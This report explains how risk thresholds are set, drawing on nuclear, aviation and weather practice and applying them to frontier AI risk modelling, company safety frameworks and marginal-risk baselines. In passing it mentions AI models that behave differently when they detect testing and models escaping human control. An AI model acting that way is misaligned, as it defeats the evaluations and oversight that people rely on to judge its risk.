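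According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), almost all statistical studies of nuclear accidents have concluded that these assessments greatly underestimate the risk. The 2012 paper adds that the error is largest for the worst accidents, because real losses include more extreme cases than the calculated curves predict. The NRC's *NUREG-1150*, a later assessment of five American plants, describes kinds of failure that engineers discovered only after 1975, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps. It advises caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, because the risk from whatever the analysts left out could easily be larger than that. The NRC still uses the method, but it combines the probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement.

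### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The NRC's caution about very small numbers has a general justification. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is:

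P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A report can supply only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about 0.000000001 to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

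A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the background theory, the model of the particular case or the arithmetic. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Their theory was adequate, but their model of the bomb left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

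The paper's main example is the fear that a particle collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis for the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the limit the analysis gave. Two other researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Part of the argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone able to make that argument must live on a planet that survived. Their corrected analysis still gave a very low probability.

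Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument can generally lower a probability as well as raise it, but they point out that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also answer the objection that, by the same reasoning, no action would be allowed, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

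P(X|not A) is the least certain number, and the paper acknowledges that people have very little idea what it should be. If it is one in a million in the example instead of one in a thousand, the total is only 2 in a billion, double the published figure. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but it can't supply a better one. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions helps more, because both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support. The same reasoning applies to the smallest figure in WASH-1400, a one-in-a-billion chance per reactor per year of an accident killing 3,300 people, because the chance that the team had missed an accident path was surely much larger than that.

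The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. It might change an estimate of 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, so they need a different kind of scrutiny. Most are somebody's opinion. The paper compares them with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which also were not based on large statistical trials, and argues that there is no alternative to using such rough evidence when a choice cannot be avoided.

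### Asking people who know

Officials were already using expert opinion this way in the 1950s. A 1957 Brookhaven study described a hypothetical reactor accident that would kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put its probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

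Expert elicitation is a more careful version of the same thing. An organiser defines the event precisely, gives specialists the available evidence, and asks each of them privately for a best estimate and a range. The specialists usually then see one another's reasons and revise their answers before the organiser combines them. The method of combining them can change the result a great deal. If five people answer 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 20 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the average is 4.9 per cent. The highest answer supplies four-fifths of that average, but lowering it from 20 to 4 per cent would not change the median.

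Judgement can work, as in Lewis and colleagues' example of horse racing. The betting odds at the start of a race agree remarkably well with long-run results, because the people who set them have watched a great many races. Specialists in engineered pandemics have had no such practice. They may know a great deal about viruses, but they have never found out whether their "1 per cent" should have been 0.1 or 10. They may also have had the same training and read the same papers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

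Forecasting panels try to make up for the lack of practice by using people with a record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate on questions about politics and economics, most of which resolve within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists estimated the chances of various disasters. They worked alone at first and then in teams, where they read one another's arguments and tried to persuade one another.

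The results, published in 2023, showed a wide gap between the median answers of the two groups:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' figure for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. Superforecasters suggested that specialists may choose their field because they already fear the worst, and specialists suggested that superforecasters may rely too much on the past, which contains no extinctions of humanity. The tournament also included some questions that could be answered sooner. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist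 expected it in 2030. AI systems did so in July 2025. This suggests that both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but the specialists' smaller error on mathematics doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

For the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters answered narrower questions. They estimated the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first as a baseline and then assuming that AI models had gained particular abilities. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent at baseline and 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

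Most of the panel did not expect a model to do this before 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already had. The only part of the panel's forecast that anyone could test was therefore about five years too late, which is a more dangerous error than being too early.

A conditional forecast is still useful to somebody designing a warning system, because it gives a probability in advance for each reading of the indicator. Taken at face value, the panel's answers imply that the annual risk had already risen fivefold by the time the study came out. They may overstate the rise, because someone who imagined the test result arriving in 2030 may have imagined other advances arriving with it, and because a written test of problem-solving is easier to pass than a laboratory project is to complete. But written conditions are supposed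 to prevent a panel from lowering its 1.5 per cent for these reasons only after a model has passed.

### From test scores to probabilities of harm

An AI company's tests measure what a model can do, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and on the obstacles they face. Safety engineers have methods for linking these factors, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that they have so far been little used for frontier AI. A few groups have tried to apply them since 2025. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes these attempts and reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what remained unsolved. Several of the paper's authors built the methods it discusses, so much of the criticism is of their own work.

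Murray and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) resembles an event tree with a key risk indicator attached. The modellers choose a scenario and break it into the number of attempts per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage if every step does. Historical data supply values for a world without AI help. Experts then look at an AI model's score on a relevant test and estimate how far a model with that score would change each value. A Monte Carlo simulation combines their estimates into a range for the expected annual damage. Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied this method to cyberattacks, with two sets of computer-security tasks as the indicators. They estimated that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled, in some cases by letting attackers do new things and in others by letting them do the same things faster or with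 less skill.

Multiplying uncertain numbers has consequences that are easy to underestimate. Here is an invented chain for the misuse of an AI model:

| Factor | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that set out to cause mass deaths | 20 per year |
| Share of them that seek an AI model's help | 20% |
| Share of those that get past the model's safeguards | 10% |
| Chance that a group with the model's help succeeds | 5% |
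| Chance that a success kills more than 100,000 people | 10% |

The product is 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one such event in 500 years. Suppose that each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, so that the true value probably lies between a third of it and three times it. If the five errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives:

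- independent errors: 3^√5 = 3^2.24, or about 12
- all errors in the same direction: 3^5 = 243

The range runs from about one event in 43 years to one in 5,800 if the errors are independent. If all five estimates err the same way, it runs from one event every two years to one in about 120,000. The true width is probably between these two. The combined factor is about 70, for example, if every pair of errors has a correlation of one half.

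Most current models treat the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of a task is likely to be good at the others, so an expert who underestimates it at one step will probably underestimate it at the rest. Modelling the links directly is laborious, because five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have forty-five. Each link also needs its own estimate, which may be as uncertain as the estimate it is meant to correct.

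This uncertainty affects comparisons much less than totals. If a new safeguard halves the share of groups that get through, it halves the product, whether the starting figure was one in 50 years or one in 50,000. Lewis and colleagues recommended fault trees for a similar purpose in 1978, to compare accident sequences and set priorities. But a company needs the total to know whether a risk is below an acceptable level.

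Another way to deal with linked factors is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others according to Bayes' rule. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. It would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time if it had the ability and 10 per cent if it did not. The chance of a serious incident within a year is 2 per cent with the ability and 0.5 per cent without it.

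- Chance of an incident before the test: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%
- Chance of the ability after a pass: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%
- Chance of an incident after a pass: 0.69 × 2% + 0.31 × 0.5% = 1.5%

One test result has nearly doubled the estimate, and anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks of this kind as a basis for AI companies' cybersecurity thresholds, which currently tend to rest on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Its example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information. A network can include defenders' measures as well as attackers' abilities. However, its tables grow quickly, because a node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 rows and a node with ten needs 1,024, and specialists have to supply most of the entries by judgement.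 Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) aims for less numerical precision and more complete coverage. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and points of contact with the world, tracing paths from each to possible harms and also working backwards from the harms. They report the results as risk bands, with the assumptions written beside them. A band is less misleading than a precise figure when the evidence is thin, but it has the same weakness as a risk matrix, because everything inside a band is treated as equal.

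The workshop participants did not agree on which of these structures suits which risk, but they saw a common problem in converting test scores into probabilities. Test designers want results that are easy to repeat and compare, whereas risk modellers need to know what happens when determined people use an AI system against defenders who respond. Scores also stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. Modellers therefore rely on expert judgement to estimate the probabilities, but few people understand both AI and, say, virology well enough to provide it. Some modellers have asked AI models to answer in place of experts. These answers can be cheap and internally consistent, but they come from the same kind of system whose danger is being measured.

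A harder problem is that nobody can check the final number. Insurers can compare a flood model with the floods that followed, but the AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and the work is meant to prevent them. The participants therefore suggested only partial remedies. Controlled trials can measure how much an AI model helps novices with one step of a task, and modellers can compare the result with the value they had assumed. Several teams can model the same risk separately, and even if they disagree about the total, they may agree about which safeguard reduces it most. Modellers can also list their assumptions and revise the estimate when one fails, for instance after a much more capable AI model is released, instead of waiting for an annual review.

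Jackson and colleagues also report the concern that a model covers only the scenarios somebody chose to include, so its total may be best understood as a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, that one safeguard is worth more than another, or that a risk is above a threshold, but it cannot show that a risk is below one.

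## Deciding where the threshold goes

A lower bound on a risk is useful only to someone who has already decided how much risk is too much. Weather forecasters simply compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Nuclear and aviation regulators start from the level of risk they think people should have to bear. AI companies mostly start from what a model can do and leave the level of risk unstated.

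### The cost-loss rule

*Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces the cost-loss model back to Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on a road as an example. A road manager can pay C to grit the road tonight, or do nothing and lose L if ice forms. If gritting always works, it costs C whatever the weather, while doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of ice. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L. In Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10 per cent.

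Measures against a catastrophe rarely prevent all the damage. If e is the share of the loss that action averts, the two choices cost on average:

- waiting: p × L
- acting: C + p × (1 − e) × L

Acting is cheaper when p × L × e is greater than C, so the threshold probability is:

p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on measures that would halve the damage from an epidemic that would otherwise cost $500 billion. The threshold probability is 1 / (0.5 × 500) = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent, because at that probability the measures prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, equal to their cost.

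The formula can also be used backwards, to work out what judgement a threshold implies. The river town evacuates when the chance of a flood is one in five, so its council must believe that an evacuation before a flood prevents harm worth at least five times what the evacuation costs. Anyone who sets a threshold makes a judgement of this kind, though few councils would put it that way.

The estimate of p may be too rough to compare with 0.4 per cent. The invented chain of AI misuse had a best estimate of 0.2 per cent a year, with a range from about 0.02 to 2.3 per cent. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the rule uses the average of the possible values. If the low, middle and high figures were equally likely, that average would be about 0.85 per cent, twice the threshold. A very uncertain risk can therefore justify a precaution when a well-measured risk with the same best estimate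 does not.

The rule fails when people treat L as unlimited. Raising L from $500 billion to $500 trillion lowers the threshold to 1 in 250,000. Counting the deaths of eight billion people at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion and a threshold of 1 in 40 million, far below any probability an expert panel can estimate. If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any threat that is not strictly impossible justifies any precaution at any price. The rule also can't rank threats, because a one-in-ten chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a one-in-a-trillion chance. Precautions can also carry catastrophic risks. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines might leak one, which would put an infinite loss on both sides of the comparison.

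One option is to keep L finite and ignore probabilities too small for anyone to estimate, although the cut-off is arbitrary. Another is to fix a total budget for catastrophic risks and spend it wherever each dollar reduces them most. This only requires comparing precautions, which is more reliable than estimating totals.

### False alarms, misses and lead time

Most alarms for a very rare event are false, even if the alarm is a good one. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. The alarm sounds before 90 per cent of catastrophes and also in 1 per cent of quiet years. In 100,000 years there would be:

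- 100 catastrophes, 90 with an alarm and 10 without
- 99,900 quiet years, 999 of them with an alarm

About 8 per cent of the alarms (90 of 1,089) would be true. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 9 per cent, while reducing false alarms from 1 per cent of quiet years to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent.

An alarm that is wrong eleven times out of twelve may still be worth obeying. In this example it raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 8 per cent, which is twenty times the threshold for the $1 billion epidemic measures. To compare alarms, CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, adds up the costs of the hits, false alarms and misses and divides by the number of forecasts. The same method, with the epidemic figures and three possible settings of the alarm, gives:

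| Setting | Catastrophes detected | Quiet years with an alarm | Alarms that are true | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 10% | 1% | $353 million |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 8% | $286 million |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 33% | $376 million |

With no alarm and no precautions, the average cost would be $500 million. The strict setting has the highest share of true alarms, but it costs the most of the three settings because it misses half the catastrophes. If the loss from a catastrophe were $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, the sensitive setting would be the cheapest, although 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

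This assumes that people keep responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate, q, the probability that people act on a warning. If q never changes, it doesn't affect the threshold, because people who ignore the warning neither pay for the precaution nor benefit from it. But a false alarm that lowers q costs more than C. A fall in q from 0.9 to 0.6 would lose a third of the benefit of every later warning. That is a reason to set the threshold above C/L, or to tell people beforehand that most alarms will be false.

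A threshold also determines the lead time, the interval between the warning and the moment when it is too late to prevent the harm. Waiting for a higher reading makes the alarm more reliable but shortens the lead time. Suppose an evacuation at 4.2 metres prevents 90 per cent of the harm from a flood, and one at 5 metres prevents only 10 per cent because the water is by then two hours away. Over sixty years with four floods, the lower threshold would lead to twenty evacuations and prevent 3.6 floods' worth of harm. The higher one would lead to about four evacuations and prevent 0.4 floods' worth. The sixteen extra evacuations are worthwhile if a flood does more than five times as much harm as an evacuation.

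The town can set a separate threshold for each step, based on how disruptive that step is. Waking the bus drivers causes very little disruption, so the council could do it at 3.6 metres, when a flood is still unlikely. The asteroid agencies also use separate thresholds, issuing warnings at a 1 per cent chance of impact and starting preparations on the ground at 10 per cent.

For an AI model, an earlier threshold has to allow for the time it takes to build safeguards and for errors in the tests. Suppose a company's models gain four points a month on a test of dangerous skills, new safeguards take five months to build, and careful attackers could get ten more points out of a model than the testers did. If the dangerous score is 60, work on the safeguards must begin at 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for reasons like these,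 but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. Bengio and colleagues note that the size of this margin differs between companies' frameworks.

### How older industries set acceptable risk

A regulator can fix the highest risk it will accept instead of weighing costs every time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews such limits in several industries. In American aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would need to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

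Regulators usually set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. Many use one in a million per year for individuals. For large accidents they often use a frequency-fatality curve, or F/N curve, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and an installation fails if its curve goes above the limit at any point.

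The slope of the limit reflects a moral judgement. Suppose accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at most once in 10,000 years. If the regulator keeps F × N (frequency times number of deaths) constant, accidents that kill 1,000 or more may happen at most once in a million years, and each death counts the same however many people die together. A regulator that considers a thousand deaths at once worse than a thousand separate deaths could make the line twice as steep on a logarithmic chart, which would allow accidents that kill 1,000 or more at most once in 100 million years.

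Regulators disagree widely about these limits. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable frequency of an event causing 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI company that wanted to borrow an existing standard would therefore have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

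Many industries use two limits with a zone between them. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those values, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator should probably install a £2 million filter that would save two lives over its working life, but a £200 million filter with the same effect would be grossly disproportionate on almost any view. The principle keeps operators looking for improvements after they have met the limit, but critics find it vague and say it can lead to excessive caution.

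The NRC bases its safety goals for nuclear plants on the risks people already face. A plant should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. If that risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant should add no more than 5 in 10 million. The goals also cover deaths across the wider population, and the NRC compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, when it chose them. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general, rather than individual plants, need new safety requirements.

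How strict a limit is depends on its scope and period as well as its figure. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. An AI company that accepted a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe in each of ten areas would be accepting a yearly chance of nearly 10 per cent overall. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period would suit a company's planning cycle, but note that a biological weapons project could take several years and fall outside it.

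### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

Campos and colleagues adapt this approach to AI in three steps. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can instead limit the probability of a scenario, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

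The developer then chooses a key risk indicator (KRI), a measured proxy for how large a source of risk is, and sets a threshold for it. Finally, it chooses a key control indicator (KCI), a measured proxy for how well a safeguard works, and sets the value the safeguard must reach once the model reaches the KRI threshold. In the paper's invented example, the KRI is a model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If the model scores 60 per cent, the developer must protect its weights against theft to security level 3 on a five-level scale. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent.

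Any two of the three values determine the third. Suppose experts estimate that, without safeguards, a model that scores 60 per cent would bring the yearly chance of such damage to 5 per cent. To meet a tolerance of 1 per cent, the safeguards must remove at least 80 per cent of the risk. If a model that scores 80 per cent would bring the chance to 20 per cent, the safeguards must remove at least 95 per cent. A company whose best safeguards remove 90 per cent can accept an initial risk of up to 10 per cent, and must stop at the score that corresponds to that risk. Campos and colleagues expect this last case to be common, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. If a company can't reach the required KCI value, it must pause development until it can.

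The difficult part is linking a score of 60 per cent to a probability of damage. The paper recommends asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by, say, 10 percentage points, and using those tasks as the test. External conditions can also change the link, so a score that was safe in January may be dangerous in June if criminals have acquired better tools for using the same model. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget with a limit for each component of an AI system, and allows for risk to change with the data, computing power, algorithm or deployment.

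### Compute, capability and risk

Companies and governments use thresholds of three main kinds for AI:

| Type | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 training operations, in the EU's AI Act | Easy to measure, even before training | A poor guide to danger |
| Capability | A model can explain how to make a lethal pathogen | Developers can test for it | Omits attackers and defences |
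| Risk | A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage | States the harm directly | Depends on unreliable estimates |

A compute threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, so a compute threshold alone may miss small dangerous models and flag many large harmless ones for evaluation. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in companies' frameworks. Some companies, notably Meta, instead list unacceptable outcomes and test whether a model could uniquely enable someone to cause them.

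Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk thresholds first and use them to choose capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk it can accept, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk exceeds that limit. Their main reason is that society cares about the harm, and a capability is only a proxy for it. Without a common measure, a company might also accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Deciding the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder to justify whatever risk a finished model turns out to pose. A risk threshold also lets developers find cheaper or better safeguards, because it doesn't prescribe any.

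Considering likelihood can also justify a looser threshold. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that was. If criminals have no access to a model, or defenders are well prepared, a capability threshold that ignores those facts may be too strict.

The main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable for this use. There are few past cases to draw on, and AI developers know much less than governments do about terrorists' abilities. A company under commercial pressure could also choose assumptions that keep its estimate just below the threshold, and the result would look more objective than it was. Koessler and colleagues accept most of this and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Crossing one might oblige a company to tell its board or bring in outside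 testers, while capability tests would remain the main basis for a release decision. To limit manipulation, a company could ask different experts about each step of an attack, so that no one person controlled the overall estimate.

The objection is strong against a rule that stops development when the estimated risk is 1.1 per cent and permits it at 0.9. It is weaker against using estimates to set capability thresholds, because a company that picks a test score without estimating the risk has the same uncertainty but hasn't written it down. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a practical test for any risk threshold: whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model had crossed it.

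Some harms suit none of these thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights, which a test of a model's abilities may not reveal. They also find no agreement on how to combine a company's separate risks into one decision, or even on whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### What companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how far companies are from stating a risk tolerance. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria derived from Campos and colleagues' proposal. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored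 the first three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24. Cohere was last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made. But in risk analysis, which covers thresholds, such a company would have scored only 39 per cent, the lowest of the four areas.

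No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, though a few gave figures for severity alone. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of this it would accept. xAI's severity figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and it gave no tolerance for loss of control. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their KRI thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI did better on AI systems that improve themselves, where one threshold was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored more than 10 per cent for measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate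 for attempts to get around them.

We can be less confident in the ranking than in these gaps. The researchers scored what companies had written, not what they did, and a company could score well by committing to a threshold that was far too high. Some of the researchers had also written the proposal behind the criteria, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored. None of the twelve documents contained a probability, though, and checking that takes little judgement.

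Companies can reply that any such number would be a guess. Campos and colleagues answer that a company has to accept some level of risk to release a model at all. Its choice of safeguards sets a tolerance even without a number, but outsiders cannot read or challenge that tolerance.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Many companies estimate marginal risk, the risk that their model adds to what would exist without it, instead of stating a total. This is often reasonable, since withholding a model protects nobody if it only repeats what a search engine already provides. The increase is also easier to estimate than the total. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

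Marginal risk needs a baseline, and companies disagree about which to use. Murray and colleagues start from a world without language models, and Barrett and colleagues start from one where attackers make no significant use of AI. Loss of control of an AI system has no such baseline, because the danger doesn't exist without the AI. Other possible baselines are human performance, the technology of a particular year, the company's previous model, or the most dangerous model a competitor has already released.

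The competitor's model is the most disputed choice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies referred to it explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the American government to regulate.

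The argument for such clauses is like one about two landowners who each maintain part of a river embankment. If one lets a stretch collapse, the fields flood anyway, and the other gains little by keeping their own stretch high. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while less careful ones went ahead.

The comparison doesn't always hold. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions: the attackers must know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The third is unlikely, since two models often have different strengths. Accidents depend on the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives harmful medical advice harms additional people. If each of two models has a separate 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is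 almost 2 per cent. A company also has to judge its competitor's model and safeguards from the outside, though it may struggle to assess even its own.

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each company judges its own accurately. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 0.5 per cent without AI, and every company accepts an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points. Ten companies release models in turn, and each adds 0.1 points to the risk left by the previous release. All ten pass, but the chance of an attack has tripled to 1.5 per cent. The third release would have failed if the increase had been measured against a fixed baseline from before AI. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives the same warning. It also finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline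 they use.

Other industries use marginal comparisons with stronger safeguards. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which prevents standards from falling. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

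The comparison is hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing them with existing tools and proprietary models, but notes that most current evaluations don't do so systematically. A comparison made at release may be out of date within weeks, because users can remove a model's protections by training it further. The framework therefore calls for new comparisons when specified changes occur, and for the most intensive testing when an open model surpasses the best closed ones.

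A company could reasonably use both kinds of baseline. Comparing itself with current competitors helps it judge whether a particular safeguard still does any good, while a fixed baseline from before AI shows how much risk the whole industry has added. Only the second can be checked against a risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set that tolerance.

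## Planning the response before the alarm

A regulator or company that sets a threshold must also decide what people will do when a reading passes it. A usable plan names the action, the person who orders it, the deadline, the resources that must be ready and the condition for standing down. The river town's plan has most of these, but it has no rule for sending people home, and nobody has checked whether the plan can be carried out in time.

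The order and the evacuation take up to five and a half of the eight hours between the threshold reading and the flood, leaving at least two and a half to spare. If the bus drivers are asleep across the valley and need three hours to reach the depot, the last bus could still be loading when the water arrives. The council can pay drivers to sleep at the depot on wet nights, or wake them at 3.6 metres, but it has to arrange either before the flood.

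Ending the response needs its own threshold. If residents may return whenever the gauge is below 4.2 metres, they could go back and forth all night while the river hovers around that height. The council might instead wait until the water has stayed below 3.8 metres for six hours and an engineer has inspected the embankment. Officers will probably be less reluctant to order an evacuation if they know in advance what conditions will end it.

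### Emergency action levels

Nuclear power has the most developed plans of this kind. The NRC requires American plants to have a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels. An emergency action level is an observable condition, such as a radiation reading or the loss of a power supply, that places the plant in one of four classes. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* gives the meaning and purpose of each:

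| Class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have slipped, with no release that needs action off the site | Staff get ready and handle information systematically |
| Alert | Safety has slipped substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities receive reports |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
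| General emergency | The core is suffering serious damage or soon will, or staff have lost control of the site to attackers | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

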